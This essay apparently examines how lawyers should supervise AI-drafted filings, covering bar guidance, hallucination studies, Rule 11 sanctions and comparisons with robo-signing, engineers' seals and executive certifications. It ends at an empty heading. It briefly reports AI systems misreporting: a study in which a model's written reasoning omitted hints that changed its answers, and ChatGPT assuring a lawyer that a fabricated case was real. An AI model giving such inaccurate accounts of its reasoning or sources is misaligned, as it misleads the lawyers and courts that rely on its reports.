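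Comparing an AI system to a junior colleague makes it clear that the signer is responsible for the work. The comparison is less helpful for deciding how much to check, because partners check some juniors' work more closely than others'. A partner may look up every case cited by an associate who started last week, but skim a memo from one who has been reliable for six years.

### Who makes the comparison

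The American Bar Association's main guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), does not describe an AI tool as a nonlawyer assistant, according to *ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024)*, a guide by the software company Vaquill AI. The opinion starts from the duty of competence, which requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and cannot do and to check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer tests a contract-summarising tool on a small set of documents, compares the summaries with the originals and finds them accurate. That lawyer would not necessarily have to check every later contract by hand.

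The comparison between AI and staff comes from state legal ethics guidance. The Florida Bar found in January 2024 that many of the standards for nonlawyer assistants gave useful guidance on AI. Legal Ethics Texas' *Opinion 705*, issued in 2025, warns that lawyers who use AI run many of the same risks as those who rely on "inexperienced or overconfident nonlawyer assistants". Both states therefore place AI below a junior lawyer, since nonlawyer assistants have no licence to practise law.

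California treats AI mainly as technology. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) presents guidance under which the duty of competence requires lawyers to "supervise technological agents", more closely as the system becomes more autonomous. But the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would change the rule on nonlawyer assistants to address how those people use AI, and would cover the software itself under the duty of competence.

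Others have compared AI to something outside the firm. North Carolina's bar considers giving substantive tasks to AI "akin to outsourcing", which requires the client's advance consent. Judge Rankin, in the Wyoming hoverboard case, compared AI output to the excerpts in a legal database, which a lawyer must follow up by reading the cases themselves.

Rankin's comparison to a database works well for citations but less well once a model chooses which arguments to make, which a database doesn't do. A witness is a worse comparison, since lawyers rely on witnesses to report what they saw. An outside expert is closer, but experts have qualifications, and the other side can question them under oath. When a model exercises something like legal judgement, a junior lawyer is probably the most useful comparison, provided the reasons for trusting a junior also apply to the model.

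### What makes it reasonable to rely on a junior?

A junior lawyer has a law degree and has usually passed a bar exam, but passing the exam is weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person. *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer* (Cline, 2026) cites research in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, passed the Uniform Bar Examination and beat the average human candidate on several parts. The exam is good evidence about a person partly because certain abilities go together in people. Someone who can answer hard questions about contract law also knows not to make up a judgment, so examiners don't have to test for it. Models that did well on the exam still invented cases. A model also has no licence that a bar authority could take away.

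A partner also knows how an associate's earlier work turned out. A firm can test a model more thoroughly than any associate would accept, by giving it 500 old research questions with known answers and marking the results. The contract example in Opinion 512 is a small test of this kind. But the results apply only to the version and task the firm tested. Mohebbi and Brewer advise lawyers to reassess a system periodically, because updates can change it, and again when they use it for new legal tasks. People change more slowly, so an associate who was careful on Friday will probably be careful on Monday. An associate also remembers being corrected, whereas a model may repeat a mistake in the next conversation unless someone has added the correction to its instructions.

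When a partner asks where a statement came from, a good junior can show the source and explain the reasoning. A model will also give an explanation, but it may be as unreliable as the original answer. This happened in the High Court insolvency case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026). A junior associate at Pinsent Masons, a large international firm, had used AI to research a point of law, and it generated false text for an insolvency rule, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026). When Judge Mullen queried the citation, the associate sent him an AI-generated explanation, which was also wrong.

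The Law Gazette quotes Mullen's view that the associate had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process". He also found that a solicitor and a partner had failed to supervise the associate properly. The legal journalist Goodman reports that they hadn't known the associate was using AI. A partner who trusts a junior may therefore be trusting a model without realising it, so the partner has to ask which parts of a draft came from one.

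Models that write out their reasoning before they answer don't fully solve this problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model since replaced, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. A lawyer can check a page the model cites by opening it, but has no equally simple way to check the model's account of why it preferred one argument to another.

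Juniors also have a career to lose, and fear of dismissal or discipline gives them a reason to look up one more case. A software company may lose customers if its product is often wrong, so it has an incentive to reduce errors in general, but it has no particular stake in any one brief. It can, however, warn the user. In *Cork*, the judge had the transcript of the associate's chat, which contained repeated reminders to check citations against authoritative sources. The associate ignored them.

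Finally, a partner can often spot a junior's errors. Hesitant wording or a thin list of authorities suggests that the associate was out of their depth, and the mistakes tend to be in the hard parts. A model can explain a difficult doctrine well but get the citation wrong, where a partner wouldn't expect a mistake. California's guidance notes that AI systems present their output in a way that "projects confidence". In a post that Goodman quotes, David Howorth of Avvoka, a contract software company, told lawyers that the harder problem is a clause that looks like good work but is wrong for the deal.

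### How often are legal AI tools wrong?

An error rate means little unless readers know what the testers counted as an error. Rodriguez distinguishes citations to nonexistent cases from citations to real cases that do not support the point, and a test may count either or both.

Opinion 512 cites a Stanford study of errors in leading legal research tools, which retrieve documents from a legal database and write an answer based on them. For the study, published as *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI research tool in about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 working without a legal database.

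The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support what it said, so a tool could do badly without inventing any cases. The figures are out of date because the companies have since replaced the models behind these products, but the study showed that connecting a model to real cases did not stop it from misdescribing them.

A randomised trial by Schwarcz and co-authors, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), came closer to the situation of someone about to sign. Law students completed six legal tasks with no AI or with one of two tools, Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, or o1-preview, a general reasoning model from OpenAI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and made students faster on most tasks. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview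 contained somewhat more. The trial measured finished work, which students had the chance to correct, so the results reflect the combination of student and tool more than either alone. They also may not apply to practising lawyers, who have clients and deadlines.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared AI with lawyers on legal research in a report published in October 2025. Three legal research products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, and lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The scores combine accuracy with the quality of the sources and how well the answer suited its purpose. Even so, the lawyers' result shows that legal research done without AI is far from perfect.

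Such tests use questions that someone wrote or selected for the purpose. They seldom involve a client's disorganised files, where the hard part may be noticing which question to ask. Goodman wrote in June 2026 that there were no reliable accuracy statistics for legal AI, because the material was confidential. This claim is too strong if it includes public tests, but it is a fair warning about everyday legal work. A firm that wants to know how often a tool is wrong in its own practice will probably have to measure this itself.

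### Does a model's opacity prevent a reasonable inquiry?

A more fundamental objection is that lawyers cannot make the inquiry Rule 11 requires when a model has done the reasoning. Greaves (2026), in *Limits of the Reasonable Inquiry*, calls the rule's standard "woefully unequipped" for AI. In her view, the usual ways of deciding whether a new technology is reliable enough to use do not apply to AI, and mistakes that involve both a person and a model upset the usual ways of assigning blame. She also argues that generative models are a "black box", so nobody can trace how a model reached its conclusion or inquire into whether its legal reasoning was legitimate. Even if such an inquiry were possible, she adds, lawyers have not agreed on what would be reasonable. She concludes that Rule 11 needs amending.

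The Rule 11 certificate concerns whether law and evidence support what the paper says. It doesn't cover the drafter's thinking, which partners can't see in an associate either, so the black box argument seems to ask the signer to examine the wrong thing. Judge Greenberg faulted the lawyers in *Garr* for not reading public reports, and Avianca's lawyers didn't know that Schwartz had used ChatGPT when they discovered that his cases were missing.

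A legal argument also sets out its reasons on the page. A brief might cite a court's decision in a similar case to support its claim that a deadline paused during a bankruptcy. A lawyer can read that decision, check whether the facts are similar, and look for later rulings that contradict it. If the argument passes these checks, it doesn't matter whether the model found it by good reasoning or by luck.

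Greaves's argument is stronger when the signer relies on something that isn't on the page. Suppose a model searches 50,000 emails and reports that none mentions a safety defect, or a brief says that no court has decided a certain question. Reading the report or the brief won't show what the model missed. Alex Smith of iManage, another legal software company, makes the similar point in Goodman's article that a model may not have access to all the relevant case law. A partner could ask an associate which databases they had searched and with what terms. With a model, the signer needs a record of the searches the software ran, because the model's own description of them may be wrong. Without that record, the signer has to run the search again or leave the claim out.

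Greaves's point about judging new technology also seems too broad. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did. A lawyer can likewise compare a tool's summaries with the original contracts without understanding the model. In an opinion described in the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026), the Alabama State Bar expects "basic due diligence on how that tool works and what it can get wrong". This must mean practical knowledge, such as whether the tool retrieves real cases and how up to date they are. No lawyer could comply if it meant understanding the model's internal calculations, which California's guidance says are unclear even to the people who create generative AI.

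So a lawyer can still check a filing drafted by an opaque model, but can reasonably take less of it on trust. The lack of an agreed standard gives Greaves a better case for amending the rule, and Rodriguez also proposes clarifying what counts as a reasonable inquiry into AI output.

### Which habits of supervision still work?

Many of a good supervisor's practices also work with an AI system. The supervisor gives clear instructions and limits what the drafter may do alone. California's guidance, for instance, says lawyers must not let an AI system file documents or communicate with a court autonomously. The supervisor also asks for a source for each important statement, opens it, and reads the whole draft before it leaves the office.

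Other habits depend on the drafter being a person. Ten good memos from an associate tell a partner something about the associate's character, so the partner can reasonably expect the same care on a different subject. Ten good memos from a model are weaker evidence about the eleventh if the subject or the model version has changed. An associate who is asked "are you sure?" may admit to a doubt, but ChatGPT told Schwartz that *Varghese*, a case it had fabricated, was real.

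Cline points out that lawyers become competent by researching and drafting as juniors, and asks whether they will stay good enough to supervise AI. A firm that gives all its first drafts to a model may save money for several years before it notices that its new partners have never found a case themselves. It could keep some of that work for associates as training, even if the model does it better.

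### Does a model that makes fewer errors deserve more reliance?

An AI system that makes fewer errors than a junior colleague improves the signed work only if fewer errors remain after the partner's review. Suppose an associate's brief contains ten errors and the partner catches eight, because most of them look wrong. A model's draft of the same brief contains only five, but they are harder to notice and the partner catches two. The associate's brief goes to court with two errors and the model's with three. If the partner reads every cited case instead of judging the draft by how it reads, and catches four of the model's five errors, only one remains.

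A model that gets a rule wrong may also repeat the error in every brief the firm files that month, whereas ten associates will not usually misunderstand the rule in the same way. The opposing firm may miss the error too if it checks those briefs with the same model. An average error rate does not show this risk, and a firm that relies heavily on one model should have someone check the model's work by other means.

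With those cautions, a partner who has good test results for a model on a particular task can reasonably check its work on that task less closely than a new associate's. The partner could spend the time saved on whatever the tests did not cover, such as whether the argument suits the client. The partner should still have someone look up every citation, because a model's good record does not help a client whose brief contains one of its rare errors.

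## Why is the signer punished, and do the penalties work?

A partner who skips that last check may have to explain to a judge why a brief cites a case that does not exist. The judge then has to decide what a penalty should achieve.

### What a penalty is for

A federal judge in Pennsylvania penalised the same lawyer twice over faulty citations. Raja Rajan, who had practised for nearly 40 years, received a $2,500 penalty in February 2025 for relying on made-up cases. He later filed another motion with wrong citations, at least one of them invented. In April 2026, in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc* (Scott, 2026), the judge fined him $5,000 and ordered more training on AI and legal ethics. Rajan had proposed $950, pointing to the damage to his reputation and the more than $73,000 in sanctions he had already paid. The judge answered that the other payments were for separate conduct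 and that repeated violations called for more deterrence.

Scott also meant the ruling as a warning to all lawyers. The fine needed to deter one signer can differ from the fine needed to deter the rest. A small fine may be enough for an embarrassed first offender, but other lawyers may conclude that getting caught costs little.

Some judges want to compensate the other side. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, an Oklahoma case that Rodriguez describes, a lawyer used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and filed eleven papers with 28 false or misleading citations. The judge ordered the law firms on the lawyer's side to pay the $23,495.90 that their opponents had spent on the matter.

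A penalty can also protect the court. Michael Wilner, hearing a dispute in a California insurance case, admitted that the false authorities in a brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked them up. In a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on nonexistent cases, and the trial judge issued it. A fine does little directly to keep false citations from misleading a judge, so judges sometimes strike the papers or remove the lawyer from the case.

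Finally, a penalty shows who was responsible for the work. Scott warned lawyers who forget their duties that "it will be your name and license on the line, not ChatGPT's". An order to tell the client what happened costs almost nothing, but it makes the signer admit the error to someone who relied on the signature.

In *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990), the Supreme Court described the central purpose of Rule 11 as deterring baseless filings and held that a judge could penalise lawyers even after they had dropped the lawsuit. Since 1993, a penalty may not exceed "what suffices to deter" the signer, or others in a similar position, from doing the same thing. The drafters expected fines to go to the court. A judge may award the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent asked for sanctions in a motion and the award is needed for effective deterrence. An opponent who spent $20,000 answering a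 false brief may therefore recover none of it under the rule if a $2,000 fine would be enough to deter the signer and others.

### Why judges no longer have to punish

Complaints about the 1983 rule, which made penalties mandatory, led the rulemakers to ask the Federal Judicial Center for evidence. The Center surveyed all 751 federal trial judges, and 583 replied. It also searched the records of about 55,000 cases in five districts, found 980 that involved Rule 11, and reviewed the opinions on the rule published from 1984 to 1989.

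Of the judges who gave an opinion, 81% thought Rule 11's overall effect was positive, and 80% wanted to keep the rule as it was. They were less impressed with it as a deterrent. Only 23% rated Rule 11 sanctions "very effective" for managing groundless litigation, while 51% gave that rating to ruling promptly on motions to dismiss. A lawyer has less reason to file a hopeless claim if a judge will dismiss it within weeks.

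Half of the judges also said that a request for sanctions usually made the opposing lawyers more hostile to each other, and 95% said that at least some of the requests were themselves groundless. Lawyers had a financial reason to request sanctions, since between 70% and 93% of the orders imposing them in the five districts included a payment to the other side. But judges refused most requests, imposing sanctions in only 20% to 31% of their rulings.

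Critics worried most that the rule would discourage novel claims, especially in civil rights cases, where lawyers often ask courts to extend the law. Only 5% of the judges thought it had impeded the law's development. One of the researchers, Thomas Willging, read the file of every civil rights case that had ended in sanctions in the five districts. He found none in which a judge had punished a good-faith argument for changing the law. The sanctioned lawyers had tended to ignore contrary precedents or not to know about them.

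One of the more persuasive claims he found came from a minority-owned subcontractor that had won a job only after cutting its bid by $208,000. It sued for the difference, arguing that a programme reserving work for minority businesses entitled it to the higher price. The subcontractor's president had testified that racial hostility played no part in the general contractor's decisions, and the judge awarded $15,000 in fees and costs as a sanction.

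Willging's reading is good evidence that judges were not punishing reasonable arguments. It cannot show whether lawyers were afraid to make such arguments, because a claim that nobody filed leaves no record and never reaches a judge.

The rulemakers concluded that the criticisms, though "frequently exaggerated", had some merit. The rule hurt plaintiffs more often than defendants. In Arizona, for instance, judges imposed sanctions in 35% of the rulings aimed at the plaintiff's side and 5% of those aimed at the defendant's. The rule also gave lawyers little reason to abandon a position once it became untenable. The rulemakers added the safe harbour to give them one. A draft from August 1991 included it but still said that judges "shall" impose a sanction, and only the final version changed this to "may".

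Congress later considered a bill to reverse most of these changes, and Shapard, Cort and colleagues surveyed judges and lawyers about it for *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. Only 22% of the judges wanted mandatory sanctions back, and 70% supported the safe harbour. But 66% thought sanctions should compensate as well as deter. Most of the judges (68%) said the amount of groundless litigation had stayed about the same since the 1993 revision, while 14% said it had shrunk and 9% said it had grown. These are impressions, but they don't suggest that lawyers became much more careless once judges could choose not to sanction them.

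### When the judge raises the matter

In the five districts that the Federal Judicial Center studied, judges started only 67 of the 1,264 original Rule 11 proceedings, or about 5%, and the other side started the rest. By contrast, Rodriguez lists 50 cases decided by late November 2025 in which lawyers had filed material hallucinated by AI, and the court acted on its own initiative in every one. This is probably because a judge can discover an invented case with a quick search. An opponent who wants sanctions has to write a separate motion and then wait 21 days, so it is easier to mention the false citation in the next brief and leave the judge to act.

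So a formerly minor part of the rule now governs most AI cases, and the federal appeals courts disagree about what it requires. The First, Third, Fifth, Sixth and Tenth Circuits apply the objective standard no matter who raised the issue. Scott, whose court is in the Third Circuit, quoted that circuit's view that the rule "requires only negligence, not bad faith". The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct "akin to contempt", a phrase from the drafters' 1993 notes. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, requires bad faith.

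The Second Circuit adopted its standard in *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003), a trademark dispute over pasta sauce. The defendants' lawyers had let their client submit a sworn statement about when he first used his labels, although other evidence strongly discredited it. The trial judge sanctioned them on his own initiative, and the appeals court reversed. The majority reasoned that because a signer has no safe harbour when the judge initiates the sanctions, lawyers might hold back legitimate evidence for fear that a judge would later call it unreasonable. Judge Underhill, dissenting, said the drafters had only predicted when judges would use this power and had not restricted it.

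The majority's worry makes sense for a client's disputed story, which may deserve a hearing even if it looks weak. It hardly applies to an invented case, since nobody loses anything when a lawyer leaves one out.

*United States v. Cohen* (2024) shows what the bad-faith standard can excuse. David Schwartz, not the Schwartz in *Mata*, filed a motion for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, that cited three cases that did not exist. Cohen had supplied them, but Schwartz assumed they came from another of Cohen's lawyers, whose skill he respected. The judge found "extreme carelessness" at most and imposed no sanction. Under *Pavelic*, a signer cannot delegate the duty to check to a trusted colleague. But in the Second Circuit, a signer who trusted a colleague can still avoid sanctions when the judge raises the matter, because an honest mistake about who did the research is not bad faith.

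Rodriguez fears that *Cohen* will revive the "empty-head, pure-heart" defence that the rulemakers had tried to abolish. So far the defence has not protected most signers. Eight of his 50 cases came from federal courts in New York and Connecticut, and six of those ended in sanctions. Judges elsewhere imposed sanctions in 39 of the other 42, but eight cases are too few for a firm comparison. Judges in the Second Circuit can also infer bad faith from what a lawyer does after the error comes to light, as Castel did in *Mata*.

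### What AI cases have cost signers

Of the 50 cases, 43 ended in sanctions under Rule 11. In the 24 cases where Rodriguez shows a fine on a single lawyer, the median was $1,500, well below the $7,500 maximum.

Orders to pay the other side's fees or costs were rarer but usually larger. There were ten, and the eight with a stated amount ranged from $1,485 to $85,567.75. A Florida judge made the largest award, against a lawyer who had misused AI in four related cases, and relied on other powers as well as Rule 11. A Michigan judge acknowledged that penalties should ordinarily go to the court but preferred that the money go to the party harmed by the violation.

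Some penalties work mainly through the signer's reputation. The Florida lawyer had to attach the sanctions order to every complaint he filed in that district for two years. In Arizona, a judge ordered a lawyer to send the ruling to every judge hearing one of her cases. Such orders may deter lawyers more than a $1,500 fine does, since a lawyer's income depends on being trusted.

The rise in cases since *Mata* is weak evidence that the penalties have failed, though Rodriguez concludes from it that they have. He quotes an Indiana judge who said in May 2025 that earlier sanctions had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent". But the number of cases also depends on how many lawyers use AI. A survey he cites found that by 2025, 54% of lawyers at private American firms were using generative AI for at least one purpose. If the number of lawyers using AI triples and the share of them who file its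 work unchecked halves, the number of cases still rises by 50%.

The decline in new cases during 2026 is equally weak evidence that penalties work, because better AI tools may explain most of it. The disagreement between appeals courts may offer a better test. If the standard matters, careless lawyers in New York should file more false citations per AI-assisted brief than careless lawyers in Pennsylvania. That comparison requires knowing how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI's help.

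Rajan's second violation shows that a fine can fail to deter even a signer who knows the risk. He had already paid one fine, and the same judge was reading his papers. He told her court that he did not normally practise law and had been in a hurry, though Scott would readily have given him more time. He asked for whatever was reasonable "to stop me from this nonsense". This sounds more like a bad habit than a calculated risk, and a required step may do more for such a signer than a bigger fine. In *Mattox*, the judge let the signing lawyer stay on the case only if he personally verified every future filing.

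### How large would a fine have to be?

Some signers do weigh the odds, at least roughly. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and finding each one and reading the cited passage takes ten minutes. At $400 an hour for the lawyer's time, the check costs $1,333. A lawyer who cares only about money and risks only a $5,000 fine will check if the chance of having to pay it is above about 27%, which is $1,333 divided by $5,000. The chance would have to be above about 89% for a $1,500 fine and about 1.6% for a bill of $85,567.75.

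The signer's chance of paying a fine is usually low, because the brief must contain a serious error, someone must notice it, and the judge must impose the fine. If the chances of these are 20%, 50% and 50%, the signer pays 5% of the time, and the fine would have to exceed about $26,700 to make checking worthwhile.

Checking only that the 20 cases exist takes about half an hour, or $200 of the lawyer's time. A $5,000 fine makes that check worthwhile if the chance of being fined is above 4%. A fine of this size might therefore persuade a lawyer to look up the citations but not to read the cases, so false quotations and misdescribed rulings would go uncaught.

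The calculation leaves out some consequences of being caught, such as losing the client or facing a disciplinary hearing. It also assumes that lawyers bear the cost of checking, though those who bill by the hour can often charge the client for it. Lawyers working for a fixed fee cannot, so they have more to gain from skipping the check and need a stronger deterrent.

Deterrence also depends on the risk that the signer perceives. Steven Schwartz did not know in 2023 that ChatGPT could invent a case, so no fine could have made him check for invented cases. The publicity about his $5,000 penalty has probably deterred other lawyers more than the amount has.

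### Rodriguez's amendments

Penalties deter best when they are certain, severe and swift, and Rodriguez proposes changes to Rule 11 aimed at all three. He wants official guidance that a reasonable inquiry into AI output means at least confirming that the authorities exist and support the points made, and that the arguments are logical, clear and sound. He would apply the objective standard even when the judge raises the matter, which would overturn *Pennie*. He would end the safe harbour for papers that cite non-existent authorities. He would also let judges award the opponent's fees on their own initiative.

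Rodriguez defends the change to the safe harbour with a story about two lawyers, Hal and Hillary. Hal files a brief with invented cases. Hillary spends hours discovering this and serves a motion for sanctions, and Hal corrects the brief within 21 days. He pays nothing, she cannot recover her costs under the rule, and he has little reason to work differently next time. Under the amendment, Hillary could go straight to the judge with a sworn statement describing how she had searched for the cases. The judge would consider Hal's correction only when choosing the penalty.

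One objection is that signers who can no longer avoid a penalty by correcting a mistake have less reason to correct it quickly. Rodriguez's draft partly addresses this, because a prompt correction could still reduce the penalty. The change might also matter less than it seems, since signers already have no safe harbour when the judge acts first, as happened in all 50 of Rodriguez's cases. The change would mainly let opponents like Hillary recover their costs.

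Lawyers who can expect payment for finding errors will look harder for false citations, which is the point of the proposal. The second objection is that they may also file motions over wrong page numbers. In the 1980s, when fee awards were normal, nearly all judges saw groundless requests for sanctions. A judge could limit such requests by awarding fees only for invented authorities and false quotations, and by refusing them when a telephone call to the other lawyer would have solved the problem.

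Rodriguez also considers the old complaint that penalties discourage vigorous advocacy. He replies that citing fake law isn't part of a lawyer's job. That is convincing for cases that don't exist, but he says in his explanatory note that the amendment would also remove the safe harbour for "other false representations of law". Lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a decision means, and an opponent could call almost any ambitious reading false. It would be safer to keep to the text of the amendment, which mentions only "non-existent legal authorities".

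The objective standard is the easiest of his proposals to defend. It would hold careless signers in New York and Pennsylvania to the same rule, and judges could still decline to penalize an understandable mistake.

### Does the nearest person take the blame?

A more basic objection is that punishing signers may let others off too lightly. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

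One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had not realised that a valve was stuck open. But the light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing has real control over the error, more than those operators had. The lawyer chose to use the tool or to sign what it produced, and can look up a citation in a minute or two without understanding the software. Blaming the signer for that kind of error is therefore fair.

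Elish's argument has more force when an employer decides which tool to use and how long a review may take. Since 1993, a firm has normally shared responsibility for its lawyers' violations; *Pavelic* had ruled this out before then. In one case Rodriguez lists, a judge in Georgia made a lawyer and his firm jointly responsible for a $1,000 fine. A firm that has to pay has a reason to give its lawyers enough time to check.

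Judges can also match each penalty to what the person controlled, as Rankin did when he fined the drafter in the Wyoming hoverboard case three times as much as each of the other signers. In a 2025 New Mexico case, the signer had relied on an outside company to draft the papers. The judge ordered the signer to pay $1,500, send the ruling to that company and report the drafter to the drafter's state bar. Reducing a penalty because the signer played a small part is risky, however, because people will keep signing without looking if the penalty is very small.

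Neither approach applies to the company that made the AI system, because Rule 11 allows penalties only against lawyers, law firms and parties. That company may be able to prevent more errors than any single signer, but fining the signer pressures the company only if customers complain or leave.

A penalty can make people more careful only if they could have acted differently. A junior lawyer with twenty minutes to approve a forty-page brief can refuse to sign it, but may lose their job. Fining the firm that set the deadline might get it to allow more time for the next brief, but fining the lawyer will not.

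## What do signatures certify in other kinds of work?

In the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when millions of borrowers had stopped paying their mortgages, some employees of American mortgage companies had about a minute for each document they signed. In about half of the states, a lender must go to court to foreclose (take and sell a defaulting borrower's home). Lenders usually asked the judge to rule without a trial and supported the request with an affidavit, a sworn written statement. In it, an employee claimed personal knowledge of the borrower's file, gave the amount owed and confirmed that the attached loan documents were true copies. The employee had to sign in front of a notary, who confirms the signer's identity.

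### An affidavit a minute

Jeffrey Stephan led a team that signed these papers for GMAC Mortgage in Pennsylvania. He testified in a Florida case in December 2009 that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which is roughly one a minute if he did nothing else during working hours. Newspapers later called people like him "robo-signers".

A case in Maine turned the practice into a national scandal. Nicolle Bradbury had lost her job and fallen behind on her mortgage. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer who had once represented banks and was volunteering for a legal aid programme, became suspicious of the affidavit against her, which Stephan had signed as a "limited signing officer". Cox questioned him under oath in June 2010. Stephan said he checked some of the figures but didn't read the rest of the affidavit, look at the attached documents or sign in front of the notary.

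GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states that September. The Maine judge withdrew his ruling against Bradbury, found that the affidavit had been filed in bad faith and awarded her legal costs. A Florida court had already penalised GMAC over similar affidavits in 2006, but the company had continued the practice.

Other companies had worked the same way. A manager at JPMorgan Chase testified that she and her colleagues signed about 18,000 documents a month. Bank of America halted foreclosure sales in all 50 states in October 2010. At DocX, a Georgia company that prepared mortgage papers for banks, workers signed one another's names, so the name "Linda Green" appeared on thousands of documents in many handwritings. DocX's founder later pleaded guilty to fraud involving more than a million documents and went to prison for five years.

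The banks replied that the affidavits were mostly right, because the borrowers had defaulted. Federal regulators partly supported them in April 2011, after reviewing about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 companies. The regulators found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, but that a few of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was in bankruptcy. They had looked mainly at the last stages of each foreclosure, so they could have missed earlier mistakes, such as payments credited to the wrong account.

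This resembles the dispute between *Garr* and *Keegan* over whether a correct result excuses a signer who did not check. An affidavit is a clearer case because the signer swears to personal knowledge. If Stephan had none, his claim to have it was false even when every figure was correct.

In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's owner, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it went towards easing the loans of people who still had their homes. About $1.5 billion was for borrowers who had lost theirs, and each received around $1,480. The companies also had to make sure that anyone signing an affidavit had reviewed the records behind it. The settlement barred the companies, which had set the pace of the work, from paying employees in ways that rewarded haste over care.

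Each affidavit looked normal, so no judge could have detected the problem by reading just one. What revealed it was the number of affidavits the same person had signed in a month. A company that asks one employee to approve a large volume of AI output creates the same kind of evidence, and it could work out the average time per approval before a court does.

### The engineer's seal

American engineers put a personal seal on plans before a client or building authority can use them. The seal certifies that the engineer supervised the work and did not just read the plans. Under the Alabama Administrative Code, the engineer must have been in "responsible charge", which means direct control, personal supervision and legal responsibility, and must have made the decisions on "technical matters of policy and design".

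North Carolina has a similar rule. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) explained in an article on a rule change that licensees still may not seal work they did not directly control and personally supervise. The revised rule drops the word "employee" and sets out what control over an assignment requires, including full professional knowledge of the work. NCDOT (2026), the state's transport department, adds in ethics training slides that the engineer must have authority to change or reject the work throughout its development and be able to answer questions about the decisions in it. The board's disciplinary powers include restricting an engineer's area of practice and requiring a new exam.

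The penalties can be heavier when people die. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the lower walkway hung, which doubled the load on some connections, and the engineering firm had approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether those connections would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural plans. The engineers argued that their profession customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but the courts held that the engineer who seals the plans can't pass on that responsibility.

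State boards have applied these rules to AI without banning it. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors lets licensees use AI as a tool if they oversee and review its output, and holds them responsible for whatever they seal. The North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) go further, requiring engineers to keep detailed records, including what they put into the AI system and what came out, to show that they were in responsible charge. Engineers should also be able to reproduce the output without AI.

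A careful review at the end may therefore not be enough. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) published an ethics case about an engineer who produced design documents with AI-assisted drafting tools and reviewed the design "at a high level". That engineer would struggle to show control throughout the development of the work. Control is also harder to exercise when software produces a complete design in minutes, because there is little unfinished work to inspect. To exercise it, the engineer would have to set the loads and materials beforehand, compare alternatives, and send the design back when a choice looks wrong.

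### The chief executive's certificate

Nobody can direct all the work behind a large company's accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress dealt with this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 by making executives vouch for the company's procedures as well as its figures.

Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and the chief financial officer each sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statements and presents the company's finances fairly. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. They must have evaluated whether the controls work and told the auditors about any serious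 weaknesses. Regulators prescribe the wording, and an executive may not authorise someone else to sign.

Many companies also require certificates from lower-level managers, although the Act doesn't require them to. Before the chief executive signs, each division head certifies that division's figures, often after collecting certificates from the managers of its factories or sales offices. A factory manager, unlike the chief executive, can know whether the stock count is right. The manager also has a reason to report a problem early, to avoid signing a false statement. But if each manager signs only because the people below have signed, nobody checks the original assurance.

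An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate under section 906 of the Act faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the violation is wilful. These penalties are hard to impose because prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the certificate was false. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. HealthSouth had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy said they had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

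A chief executive who signs without knowing that the accounts are false may avoid prison but still lose bonuses under a different section. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, regulators can recover bonuses the chief executive received in the year after the false figures came out. The Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that this applies even if the executive took no part in the misconduct.

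### Authorship of a scientific paper

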